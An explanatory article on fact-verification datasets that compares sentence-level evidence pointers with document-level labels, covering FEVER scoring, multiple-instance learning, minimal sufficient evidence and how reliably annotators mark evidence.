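# Sentence-Level and Document-Level Evidence in Fact-Verification Datasets

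## Claims, evidence and labels in fact-verification datasets

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a body of text supports a statement, refutes it or does neither. Researchers in natural language processing build datasets of statements, each with a verdict that people reached by reading a source. They use these datasets to train verifiers, which are models that take a statement and source text and return a verdict, and to test them on new statements. The datasets differ in how precisely they link a verdict to its source. In some, annotators marked the exact sentences that justify each verdict. Others link the verdict only to a whole article, so a reader has to go through the article to find out why the verdict holds.

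### The parts of an example

Many later datasets follow the design of FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), which checks claims against the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, give the example claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the ..." which is labeled Supported. The dataset stores two sentences as evidence for this label. One, from the page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, identifies them as the Rodney King riots and places them in Los Angeles County. The other, from the page on Los Angeles County, gives its rank as the most populous county in the country. A reader needs both sentences to verify the claim.

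An evidence pointer marks the exact part of a source that justifies a verdict. An evidence set is a group of sentences that together suffice to support or refute a claim, as the two Los Angeles sentences do. A claim can have several evidence sets, since different sentences may state the same fact. The Rodney King claim is harder than most in FEVER, where only 16.82% of claims need more than one sentence and 12.15% need sentences from more than one page. Without the pointers, a verdict attached only to the two full pages would be a document-level label.

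Verdicts are relative to the source, so Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" and chose Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo. These verdicts are based on entailment. One text entails another if someone who reads the first would conclude that the second is true. Entailment is looser than logical proof, and it works in only one direction here. The two Los Angeles sentences entail the claim, but the claim does not entail them because it never mentions Los Angeles. If a reader of the source would conclude that the claim is false, the verdict is Refuted. If the source does not settle whether the claim is true or false, the verdict is not enough information, or NEI.

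Datasets differ on when a claim is Refuted and when it is NEI. If the claim is "Shakira is Canadian" and the only evidence describes her as a Colombian singer, the correct label in Thorne and colleagues' *FEVER* is NEI, because a person can hold two citizenships. For *FEVEROUS*, a successor to FEVER that adds tables, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) told annotators to consider whether the claim would mislead them given the evidence they had found, which makes the same claim Refuted. A verifier trained on one dataset can therefore be marked wrong on the other for an answer that its own training data counted as right. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) merges the two labels into a single Not-Supported class. When another annotator relabelled 100 of its claims, 63% of the new labels matched the majority label with Refuted and NEI kept separate, and 90% matched after they were merged.

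### From claim to verdict

A checking system usually has to find its evidence before it can judge anything. The baseline that Thorne and colleagues published does this in three steps:

1. Document retrieval ranks Wikipedia pages by the words they share with the claim, with more weight on rare words, and keeps the top five. For the Rodney King claim, both the riots page and the county page have to be among them.
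2. Sentence selection ranks the sentences of those pages in the same way and again keeps five.
3. An entailment model reads the claim beside the five sentences and returns a verdict.

Later steps cannot recover evidence that an earlier step misses. On FEVER's development data, the five retrieved pages contained a complete evidence set for 55.30% of the claims that had one, and the five selected sentences did so for 44.22%. On the test data, the system's label accuracy (the share of claims given the right verdict, regardless of the evidence retrieved) was 50.91%, compared with about a third for guessing. The figure fell to 31.87% when a Supported or Refuted verdict also had to come with a complete evidence set, the requirement used in what is now called the FEVER score. Retrieval is harder for claims that depend on more pages. Jiang and colleagues retrieved 100 documents for each HoVer claim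 and found every article needed for 80% of two-article claims, 39% of three-article claims and 15% of four-article claims.

Retrieval is still the weak point, even with much stronger models. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on four datasets, from random guessing to the two best systems of a 2025 competition. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced the retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by human annotators. They also describe newer systems, such as FIRE, in which the verifier requests another search when its confidence is low, so retrieving evidence and judging the claim no longer happen in a fixed order.

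### Two kinds of granularity

Source granularity is the size of the unit of source text that a verifier checks a claim against or that a citation points to. Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, varied it while keeping the claims and their verdicts fixed. They made one version of FEVER that pairs each claim with evidence sentences and another that pairs it with a Wikipedia paragraph. The evidence averages 35.9 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the sentence version and 368.7 in the paragraph version.

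Output granularity is the size of the unit of generated text that receives a verdict, which may be a whole response, a sentence, a single fact or a span of words. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small verifier of the same name, gives an example. A model's one-sentence summary of an interview says that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as outside their control and that experts disagree. The sentence contains four facts, two about what the airlines argue and two about what the experts dispute. One of the four is unsupported, because the expert in the interview accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. When the sentence is checked against the interview as a whole, all of it is marked as unsupported, whereas checking each fact against the same interview identifies the one that is wrong.

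The share of claims labelled Supported can depend heavily on whether whole claims or their parts are judged. For *WICE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) took sentences from Wikipedia, used a language model to split each into about three subclaims, and had people judge them against the web articles that Wikipedia cites. In the development data, 33.0% of the full claims are Supported, against 55.8% of the subclaims. Annotators also marked the supporting sentences, on average 1.9 per subclaim in articles of about 120 sentences, so the dataset is fine-grained in both its claims and its evidence. FEVER is fine-grained only in its evidence, since each of its short claims gets a single verdict.

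Much of the confusion comes from using the same terms for different things. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025), which introduces Czech and Slovak data with evidence marked as spans of words, uses "fine-grained" to describe the evidence. Kamoi and colleagues use the term for splitting up the claim. In *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) use "granularity" for the unit of output that annotators label and detectors predict, and warn that scores at different units are not directly comparable.

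### What the datasets mark

Some datasets give a verifier no source text. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 short statements that editors at PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, had graded on a six-step scale. PolitiFact supported each grade with a written analysis and links, but Wang's models saw only the statement and facts about the speaker. The best model picked the right grade 27.4% of the time, against 20.8% for always choosing the most common grade. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) used the 49,718 links in 13,106 PolitiFact articles to locate evidence, and had language models rewrite the linked sentences so that each could stand alone. Using these sentences improved verdict prediction by 10 to 20 points of macro-F1, a score that averages over the verdict classes.

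The Fake News Challenge of 2017 gave systems a headline and a whole news article, and they had to decide whether the article agrees with the headline, disagrees with it, discusses it or is unrelated to it. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) shows why a label for the whole article might be useful. One headline in the data reports that Gazans fled floods as Israel opened dams. An article that disagrees quotes an Israeli denial that any such dams exist, but its fourth sentence, about evacuated families, would agree with the headline if read alone.

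SciFact has annotations at both the document and sentence levels. In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) had experts give a verdict on each pair of a scientific claim and a research abstract, then mark the rationale. A rationale is the smallest group of sentences that, read in the context of the abstract, would lead an expert to that verdict. Some sentences are context-dependent. For example, one that begins "This treatment" justifies little until the reader knows which treatment it refers to. Nearly all of SciFact's rationales (1,542 of 1,645) are one sentence long.

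FEVEROUS extends evidence pointers to table cells. In one of its examples, two cells of an election table refute a claim about how many votes an Italian politician won. Aly and colleagues store the page title, section titles and table headers with each piece of evidence as context, but do not count them as evidence. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses evidence from the open web and replaces marked sentences with questions and answers. Its annotators broke each claim into 2.6 questions on average and supported every answer with a link to a web page. About half of the answers are extracts from the page and a quarter are in the annotator's own words, so the link leads to a page and the answer gives the detail. Scoring such evidence requires approximate matching, because two annotators rarely write the same question.

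| Dataset | Year | Size | What the evidence mark covers | Verdicts | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 2017 | 12,836 statements | No evidence | Pants-fire, false, barely-true, half-true, mostly-true, true | Wang |
| Fake News Challenge | 2017 | 75,385 headline–article pairs | Whole article | Agree, disagree, discuss, unrelated | Hanselowski and colleagues |
| SciFact | 2020 | 1,409 claims | Abstract, plus sentences within it | Supports, refutes, no information | Wadden and colleagues |
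| FEVER | 2018 | 185,445 claims | Sentences | Supported, refuted, NEI | Thorne and colleagues |
| HoVer | 2020 | 26,171 claims | Sentences from up to four articles | Supported, not supported | Jiang and colleagues |
| WiCE | 2023 | 1,967 claims, split into 5,377 subclaims | Sentences in cited web articles | Supported, partially supported, not supported | Kamoi and colleagues |
| FEVEROUS | 2021 | 87,026 claims | Sentences and table cells | Supports, refutes, NEI | Aly and colleagues |
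| AVeriTeC | 2023 | 4,568 claims | Question–answer pairs with links to web pages | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | Schlichtkrull and colleagues |

AVeriTeC has grown since its release, and Usmanova and colleagues used 5,783 of its claims. The dataset's fourth verdict covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out.

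The granularity of evidence is related to the kind of claim. Aly and colleagues point out that fine-grained evidence for claims from fact-checking sites can be prohibitively expensive to annotate. The big sentence-level datasets (FEVER, HoVer, FEVEROUS) therefore use claims that annotators wrote for them, whereas LIAR and AVeriTeC use claims that people had made in public. WiCE is an exception because its claims are sentences that Wikipedia editors wrote. SciFact is hard to classify because its claims are rewritten from sentences in which one paper cites another. Wadden and colleagues call these claims natural, while Schlichtkrull and colleagues list them as synthetic. FEVER and AVeriTeC differ in their claims as well as their evidence, which affects any comparison of a verifier's scores on them. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same claims throughout their comparison.

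### The same check on generated text

Claims, evidence and labels are now also used to check the output of language models. A model that summarises a document, or answers a question from texts retrieved by a search (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), can produce content that its source does not support. Such content is a hallucination relative to that source, even if it happens to be true. *MiniCheck* calls checking a statement against grounding documents a "shared primitive operation" of these settings, and its benchmark includes WiCE alongside summaries and search-engine answers. In *FactCG* (2025), a claim c passes if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to doc, c is true", so contradicted and unverifiable claims both fail. *InFi-Check* (2026) also provides evidence, pairing each machine-written claim with the source sentences that ground it. Similar checks apply to citations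 in RAG answers, where citation recall measures how fully the cited texts together support a statement, and citation precision measures how many of them bear on it. Both measures depend on the unit of output being checked. *Wyvern* (2026) checks single facts, because a source may support only part of a sentence.

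## What a document-level label leaves undetermined

The main argument for evidence pointers is that a verdict on a whole document is consistent with many different explanations of why the verdict holds. Let c be a claim and D a document of n sentences, s₁ to sₙ. Let y be the verdict and G the collection of evidence sets that annotators marked, called gold evidence sets. A dataset with document-level labels provides c, D and y, and a dataset with evidence pointers adds G. If a claim draws on several pages, as the Rodney King claim does, D can include the sentences of all those pages.

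### The FEVER score

A system in the FEVER task returns a verdict ŷ and a set Ê of at most five sentences. It earns a point for a claim if

ŷ = y, and (y = NEI, or E ⊆ Ê for at least one E in G)

and earns nothing otherwise. The expression E ⊆ Ê means that every sentence of E is among the sentences returned. The FEVER score is the share of claims that earn the point.

Suppose a system labels the Rodney King claim Supported but returns only the sentence about the riots, not the one about the county. The label is correct, but the system's FEVER score for the claim is zero because nothing it returned shows that Los Angeles County is the most populous. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives no credit for partial evidence. If the system returned both sentences along with three irrelevant ones, it would get full credit. Answering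 NEI every time scores 33.33%, since a third of the test claims are NEI and need no evidence.

The formula has no penalty for irrelevant sentences. Aly and colleagues, who use the same rule for FEVEROUS, left one out because annotators are unlikely to find all the valid evidence, and a penalty would lower a system's score for returning valid sentences that the annotators missed. Without a limit on Ê, a system could return the whole document and meet the evidence condition every time, so its score would equal its label accuracy. Nie, Chen and Bansal (2018) explain in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* that the limit is five sentences because no claim in the hidden test set needs more.

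### The document label as a bag label

A model that learns only from document-level labels faces a problem known as multiple-instance learning. Each training example is a bag of items with one label for the whole bag. The items have labels too, but the learner never sees them. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, whose applications include medical images with a single diagnosis per image, write the relation as

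Y = max(y₁, …, yₙ)

The bag is positive (Y = 1) if at least one item is positive, and negative (Y = 0) otherwise. Here Y = 1 can mean that the document supports the claim, and yₖ = 1 that sentence k supports it.

If Y = 0, every sentence label must be 0. If Y = 1, at least one sentence label must be 1, but the document label doesn't determine which. A document of ten sentences has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets, and any of them could be the set of sentences labeled 1. With twenty sentences there are more than a million. A person who reads the document can rule out nearly all of these subsets, but a model in training has only the labels to guide it. Labels on many documents do narrow the options, since a model can learn which features tend to occur with support, but those features need not be the evidence.

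The max rule also fails when a claim needs two sentences jointly. Neither the riots sentence nor the county sentence entails the Rodney King claim by itself, so both sentence labels are 0 and their maximum is 0, although the document supports the claim. Labelling each relevant sentence 1 would give the right result here, but a document with only the riots sentence would then also count as supporting the claim. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey, gives a similar example in which a model can recognise a beach only if it finds two kinds of region in the same image, so methods that rely on the max rule fail. Claims of this kind are a minority in FEVER but make up all of HoVer.

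Systems that judge sentences one by one can miss evidence that is sufficient only in combination. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) ranked evidence sentences so that a reader could stop as soon as the evidence sufficed. A ranking scores 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of unnecessary sentences the reader has to go through. An entailment model that scored each sentence separately averaged 0.67 on claims that needed one sentence, 0.12 on claims that needed two and 0.05 on claims that needed three or more. GPT-4o, which chose each sentence in light of those it had already chosen, averaged 0.94, 0.73 and 0.51. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in a safeguard of their own system, which accepted a Supported verdict only if at least one passage supported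 the claim with enough confidence. In two cases the verifier correctly answered Supported based on two passages but marked each as partial support, so the safeguard changed the answer to NEI.

The repair is to take the maximum over sets of sentences. Let f(c, S) = 1 if the sentences in S, read together, support c. Then

Y = max f(c, S), over all non-empty subsets S of D

which is how FEVER's evidence sets work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, add that if a set supports a claim, so does any larger set that contains it. On this view D itself is always a sufficient set for a supported claim. A document-level label is therefore a pointer to the largest possible evidence set, and an evidence pointer adds information only if it marks something smaller.

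### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Since a document-level label fits so many subsets, it cannot be used to detect a system that reaches the right verdict from the wrong sentences. *Multiple Instance Verification* (Xu, Frank and Holmes, 2024) compared verdict accuracy with evidence selection. In its version of FEVER, each example was a claim with a bag of Wikipedia passages, and the training label showed only whether some passage supported the claim. The models assigned a weight to each passage, and the researchers checked these weights against the passages that people had marked as evidence. They did the same for signatures, where the model decides whether a new signature matches any of the genuine ones in a bag. The evidence figures below are roughly the chance that a relevant item gets a higher weight than an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is random.

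| Model | FEVER accuracy | FEVER evidence | Signature accuracy | Signature evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single match (baseline) | 77.8% | 0.584 | 59.4% | 0.738 |
| Gated attention, from Ilse and colleagues | 77.7% | 0.644 | 54.7% | 0.533 |
| Transformer-style pooling | 77.0% | 0.620 | 64.1% | 0.558 |
| Xu and colleagues' distance-based model | 81.7% | 0.851 | 67.4% | 0.993 |

On signatures, transformer-style pooling was more accurate than the baseline but much worse at finding the matching signatures, so many of its correct answers rested on the wrong items. On FEVER, the distance-based model was about four points more accurate than the baseline, a much smaller gap than the one between their evidence scores (0.851 against 0.584). Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a model relied on, but the pattern is clear enough. The results also support training on document-level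 labels, because the distance-based model learned to find evidence without seeing any pointers, which Xu and colleagues needed only to check whether it had.

Reasoning that differs from an expert's can still be valid. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave language models 84 false claims that misrepresent a scientific study, so a system that always answered "Incorrect" without reading anything would have a perfect verdict score. With the full study and a detailed prompt, GPT-5 gave the right verdict in 74.6% of runs, but its reasoning matched the expert's for only 32.1% of the claims. The researchers then checked whether the unmatched reasoning was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. Of GPT-5's 158 separate lines of reasoning, 81.6% either matched an expert's or passed this check. This figure may be too high because GPT-5 was one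 of the three judges.

A full FEVER score doesn't prove that a system reasoned well. A system that returns five sentences could have used any of their 31 non-empty subsets, so it can return the gold set and still base its verdict on something else. The score does show that the returned sentences included sufficient evidence for a reader to check.

### Partial support

Suppose D contains the page on the riots but not the page on the county. D then supports the part of the Rodney King claim that says the riots took place in a US county, but leaves open whether that county is the most populous. The label is NEI, the same label the claim would get from a page about an unrelated film. Similarly, a Refuted label does not show which part of a compound claim is false or whether the rest is true, because one false part is enough to refute the whole claim.

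Li and colleagues distinguish full support, where a set of sentences entails all of a claim, from partial support, where it entails only some of it. Any non-empty proper subset of a minimal set gives partial support, so pointers show how the parts of a supported claim divide among its evidence sentences. Pointers do not help with the half-supported Rodney King claim, because FEVER's annotators recorded no evidence for NEI claims. Showing which half is supported requires labels for smaller units, such as WiCE's subclaims. WiCE's "partially supported" label for whole claims does not show which part is unsupported. Li and colleagues found this label the hardest for their language model to predict, which they attributed to the lack of a precise definition.

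### Errors of retrieval and errors of judgment

When a system gives a wrong verdict, its developers need to know whether it failed to find the evidence or misread it. Gold sets let them test this mechanically, by checking whether the passages that reached the verifier contain a complete set. Pavlíček and colleagues applied this test, the same subset condition as in the FEVER score, to 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, a follow-up with adversarially written claims. When their system searched small collections that held only annotated evidence, it made 62 errors on claims that had evidence, and in 56 of them the verifier had received a complete gold set. More elaborate search used two to nine times as many model calls and did not consistently improve accuracy.

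One of these errors concerned the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved the annotated sentence, which states that the holiday honours those contributions. The verifier concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A safeguard changed the verdict to NEI because no passage backed it. Accuracy counts this as one wrong answer, but the pointer to the annotated sentence shows that retrieval succeeded, and the saved reasoning shows what went wrong afterwards.

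The diagnosis is much less certain when a label cites only a whole page. In a second experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia and, for AVeriTeC, the archived web pages collected for each claim. For those web pages, they could check only whether the verifier had received some passage from each cited page, not whether it had received the relevant one. A missing page was not conclusive either. The collection lacked at least one cited page for 60 AVeriTeC claims, but the system still judged 23 of them correctly, perhaps using evidence that the annotators had not cited.

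Researchers can separate the two kinds of error without marking sentences. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) classified the retrieved text as a whole by whether it contained enough information to answer a question. Larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o, did well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller models, such as Gemma 2, often hallucinated or abstained even with sufficient text. This method needs a new judgment for every set of retrieved passages, whereas developers can reuse a gold set with any search system. A document-level label cannot replace that judgment, because a verdict that holds for all of D may not hold for the fragments that a search returns.

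### The case for document-level labels

A sentence may be unclear outside its document. FEVER's annotators had to judge whether they would believe or reject a claim given only the selected sentences, but they knew which page each sentence came from. For the claim "David Beckham was with United," Thorne and colleagues note that an annotator might accept a sentence about his European debut for Manchester United, although Wikipedia has many other entities called United, including an airline. Annotators could also use a page's title to resolve a pronoun, and the interface did not record when they did. Some gold sets are therefore sufficient only with context that the dataset leaves out, whereas a document-level label includes that context.

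Gold sets are also never complete. An annotator asked to find all possible evidence for the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor" added 34 sentences, mostly film listings. A system that returns a valid sentence missing from G gets a FEVER score of zero, the same as a system that returns nonsense. Document-level labels for supported and refuted claims avoid this problem, because any sufficient sentence in D justifies the label. NEI labels are more vulnerable, because one overlooked sentence can make them wrong. A recheck after the first FEVER competition overturned 87 of them.

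The last objection is that a document-level label better reflects how much people read when they check a claim seriously. Sometimes the evidence lies in the nature of the source. In Pavlíček and colleagues' study, several AVeriTeC claims were labeled Refuted because they came from a satirical or fabricated news site, and the verifier abstained on four of them on the grounds that the passages did not address the event. But full documents do not always help models. In Ghafoor and colleagues' experiment with the detailed prompt, GPT-5 gave the right verdict more often with the full study than with selected passages (74.6% against 69.1%), while Qwen3-32B did slightly better with the passages (77.0% against 73.4%). With 84 claims, these gaps amount to only a few claims each.

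### Minimal sufficient evidence

Part of this disagreement comes from leaving "evidence" undefined. A set S is minimal sufficient evidence for a claim if it supports the claim and no smaller set within it does:

f(c, S) = 1, and f(c, S′) = 0 for every non-empty proper subset S′ of S

Refuting evidence works the same way, with f marking refutation. Alt and colleagues give the example of the claim that *Telos* is an album by a band formed in New York City. According to sentence 1, the album is by the band Forevermore, and according to sentence 3, the band is from Indianapolis. Sentence 5 repeats the content of sentence 1. Sentences 1 and 3 are minimal sufficient evidence against the claim, and so are 3 and 5. All three together are sufficient but not minimal, and 1 and 5 together are not sufficient.

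Li and colleagues also want the set to be as small as possible. Their method tests single sentences, then pairs, then larger groups, and stops at the first size where some group fully supports the claim. With a PaLM 2 model, its top choice exactly matched an annotated set 64.0% of the time on WiCE, against 45.6% when they asked the model for the set directly. The search is NP-hard, so its running time can grow explosively with the number of sentences, and they recommend it for building datasets rather than for live systems. Minimal sets seem to keep most of the important information. On WiCE, the smallest annotated sets averaged 37 words against 72 for all the annotated evidence combined, and a model could reconstruct the claims almost as well from the smaller sets.

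The definition answers the objection about context if the selected sentences must be sufficient on their own. If a sentence begins "This treatment," the set must also include the sentence that names the treatment. Nie and colleagues count the page title as a sentence of the document, so a set can include that too. Li and colleagues complain that annotators break minimality by selecting extra sentences for context, but a sentence the reader needs to understand the evidence is not redundant. The resulting sets will be larger, however, and harder for systems to return in full.

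It helps less with incomplete gold sets. A reviewer can test an unlisted set by asking whether it suffices and whether it would still suffice with a sentence removed. The FEVER score only compares Ê with the listed sets, so a valid set missing from the list scores zero.

The rule that adding sentences never undoes support holds only if no other sentence in the document changes the verdict. In the Fake News Challenge article about Gaza floods, the sentence about evacuated families would be minimal sufficient evidence for the headline, yet the article as a whole disagrees with the headline. A stricter definition could require the verdict to survive the addition of any other sentence in D, but someone would have to read all of D to confirm that it does. For some claims, only the whole document is sufficient evidence. If the claim is that a trial report mentions no side effects, the minimal sufficient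 evidence is the entire report, so a document-level label already identifies the evidence as precisely as possible.

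## How reliably people mark evidence sentences

Minimal sufficient evidence is harder to collect than to define, because annotators have to find it in pages, often within a few minutes. Dataset builders check the annotations by giving the same claims to several people or having experts redo a sample. Annotators usually agree more on the verdict than on which sentences support it. The size of the gap depends on the dataset and how the researchers measured agreement.

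### How FEVER's annotators worked

FEVER's claims come from sentences in the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. An annotator received one sentence at random and wrote short claims about the subject of the page, each containing a single piece of information. The annotator then altered the claims by rephrasing or negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing something in them with a similar or dissimilar thing. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" could become "Barack Obama visited France." Claims written from the source sentence alone would have been close copies of it, so Thorne and colleagues also showed annotators the first sentence of each page that the source sentence linked to. A sentence about Canada's forests and tundra and a definition of tundra led to the claim "In some areas of Canada, it is difficult for trees to grow."

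Annotators added verdicts and evidence in a separate stage. They knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence, so they had to search for the evidence. They could use the introductions of the claim's main page and of the pages that page links to, and could add any other Wikipedia page. For 31.75% of claims, they found more than one suitable sentence.

Annotators judged claims from the selected sentences alone, and could use common sense but not their own knowledge of the world. For the claim "Colin Firth is a Gemini," a reader who knows the zodiac needs only Firth's birth date (10 September 1960), but the guidelines also require a second sentence, from the page on Gemini, giving the sign's dates.

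### What the checks on FEVER found

Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims, about 4% of the data. Their agreement on the verdict was 0.6841 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree if everyone chose labels at random in their observed proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. FEVER's overall label proportions give a Pₑ of about 0.38, so its kappa of 0.68 means that about 80% of pairs agreed. Thorne and colleagues compare the 0.68 with 0.7 for an earlier dataset whose annotators were given the evidence instead of having to search for it.

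That kappa measures agreement only on verdicts. To check the evidence, expert "super-annotators" searched all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence for 1% of the data. The experts selected 95.42% of the sentences that ordinary annotators had marked (precision), and ordinary annotators had marked 72.36% of the sentences that the experts selected (recall). A marked sentence in FEVER is therefore almost always good evidence, but an unmarked sentence may be too.

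Some evidence is missing because the guidelines told ordinary annotators to select only the first of several equally relevant entries, such as a list of films. An annotator who followed this rule on the Akshay Kumar claim, which has many film listings, would have had very low recall without making a mistake. The gaps still matter when researchers use the annotations as an answer key. In about a fifth of the errors examined, the baseline system had found valid evidence that annotators missed.

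The researchers also re-examined 227 examples themselves and found 91.2% of them correct. Only 4 had the wrong verdict. In most of the faulty examples the verdict was right, but the selected sentences did not fully justify it.

For example, the marked sentence refutes the Shakira claim only if one assumes, as the annotator did, that nobody holds two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues therefore told annotators to err on the side of caution and label the claim Refuted only if they found something more explicit, such as a statement that she had been denied Canadian citizenship. The annotator's assumption is visible only because the evidence sentence was marked, and a document-level label would not have shown it. In one of the guidelines' own examples, the first sentence of George Washington's page is supposed to be enough to support the claim that he was a soldier born in 1732, but the sentence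 as printed there has no birth year.

### Two experts reading the same abstract

SciFact allows a cleaner comparison because both annotators are given the same short abstract. In *MULTIVERS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) had two annotators independently label 151 claim–abstract pairs. They treated the first annotator's answers as correct and scored the second's as a system's predictions, using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The second annotator scored 89.1 on the abstract's verdict and 67.4 on the sentences.

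The sentence score also requires the right verdict, so disagreements about the verdict lower both figures. The further drop of about 22 points roughly measures how often the experts agreed on the verdict but chose different sentences. Wadden and colleagues conclude that the choice of rationales is "somewhat subjective." Two experts can choose different sentences and both find good evidence, because an abstract may give a result once with numbers and again in its conclusion.

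The researchers' own model, MultiVerS, scored 75.0 on the sentences, higher than the second expert, but only 80.9 on the verdict. One likely reason for the higher sentence score is that a model trained on SciFact learns its annotators' habits, such as a preference for concluding sentences, which another expert may not share. Scoring above human agreement on this measure is therefore only a weak sign that a model finds better evidence than people do.

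SciFact's standard also differs from FEVER's, since a rationale need only justify the verdict in the context of its abstract. Of 128 test examples that one annotator re-examined, 46 had rationales that were sufficient only with that context and so would not meet FEVER's standard. For example, one claim is that errors in giving intravenous drugs are most common with bolus doses (single doses given all at once). The marked sentence, "Most errors occurred when giving bolus doses," does not specify the kind of error. Low agreement between two datasets' marks could therefore result from different instructions.

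### Verdicts and sentences in the same dataset

Hanselowski, Stab and colleagues (2019) collected 6,422 claims for *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* from Snopes, a US fact-checking site whose articles quote passages from their sources. Crowd workers first labelled whether each passage agreed with the claim, refuted it or took no stance. In the passages that took a stance, they then marked the relevant sentences, choosing 2.3 of 6.5 on average. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of labels, was 0.70 for stance and 0.55 for sentences. Each figure compares two groups of workers after a statistical model merged the answers within each group, so two individual workers would probably agree less. On the sentences of 200 passages, agreement between experts and the crowd was 0.56, about the same as between the two groups of workers.

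Hanselowski and colleagues attribute disagreement among workers to partial evidence. One claim is that Fox News will shut down for routine maintenance on 21 January 2013. In the quoted passage, one sentence announces the shutdown and another gives the date, and workers marked both. The researchers imagine vaguer versions of the announcement, ending with "Fox News made an announcement today," and find no clear point at which a sentence stops being evidence. The minimal sufficiency test would help by excluding the vaguest version, which adds nothing to a set that already supports the claim. The workers had a looser instruction to pick sentences directly relevant to the claim. They marked no sentences in 707 of the 8,998 passages with a stance, often because they saw no clear connection to the claim. A dataset with only passage-level labels would have kept these passages without showing the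 problem.

AmbiFC (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) has verdicts on whole passages and labels on each sentence within them. Workers rewrote yes/no search-engine questions as claims, then checked the claims against full Wikipedia pages, split into passages of up to 20 sentences. Two workers judged each passage, and three more joined if either of the first two saw supporting or refuting evidence. Workers could also flag borderline judgments. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that allows for different numbers of annotators per item.

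| AmbiFC passages | Agreement on passage verdict | Agreement on sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| All data collected | 0.488 | 0.394 |
| No borderline flag | 0.815 | 0.595 |
| No borderline flag, at least five annotators | 0.553 | 0.560 |
| Borderline flag, at least five annotators | 0.206 | 0.302 |

Agreement is higher on verdicts than on sentences in the first two rows, which include many passages where both initial workers saw no evidence. This advantage disappears for passages that at least five people read, and on borderline passages the workers agreed more about sentences than about verdicts. Whether people agree more on verdicts than on sentences may therefore depend on how many easy cases with no evidence a dataset contains.

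Many of the disputes are about what the claim means. For example, seven workers judged the claim that Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK, given evidence that the coins have the same size, weight and metal as British coins and sometimes circulate there. One chose supported, two refuted and four neutral, depending partly on whether they took "can" to mean "are able to" or "are legally allowed to." How people read the claim also affects which sentences they mark. Across 15,814 passages, most of them borderline, Glockner and colleagues found that agreement on which sentences were evidence was 0.264 among all workers who read a passage but 0.565 among those who gave the same verdict. A person's marks are therefore hard to interpret unless you know that person's verdict. Carelessness explains little of the disagreement, since the researchers found departures from the guidelines in only 3.2%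 of the tasks they reviewed.

Results from an earlier version of the dataset support labelling whole sections. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) found both supporting and refuting sentences in 11.3% of the sections that support a claim and 23.1% of those that refute one, so a single sentence from such a section could lead a reader to the wrong verdict. Agreement on verdicts was higher for introductions (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.522) than for all sections together (0.361). This may help explain FEVER's higher figure, since FEVER uses only introductions.

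In WiCE, a language model split claims into subclaims. Before any labelling, workers checked the splits for 700 claims. The subclaims covered the whole claim in 92.3% of cases, and 97.7% of the subclaims were accurate. Kamoi and colleagues corrected the errors by hand. When a subclaim had only partial support, workers also marked its unsupported words, which made up 25.2% of the words in such subclaims. Agreement on the verdicts was 0.62 (Krippendorff's alpha).

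WiCE derives each claim's label from its subclaims by a rule, without anyone judging the whole claim: a claim is Supported if all its subclaims are Supported, Not Supported if none has any support, and Partially Supported otherwise. A single wrong verdict on a subclaim can therefore change the label of a fully supported claim. When workers marked different sufficient sets of evidence for the same subclaim, WiCE keeps them all. It then forms the claim's evidence sets by combining one set from each subclaim in every possible way. If one subclaim has two sets and another has three, the claim has up to six.

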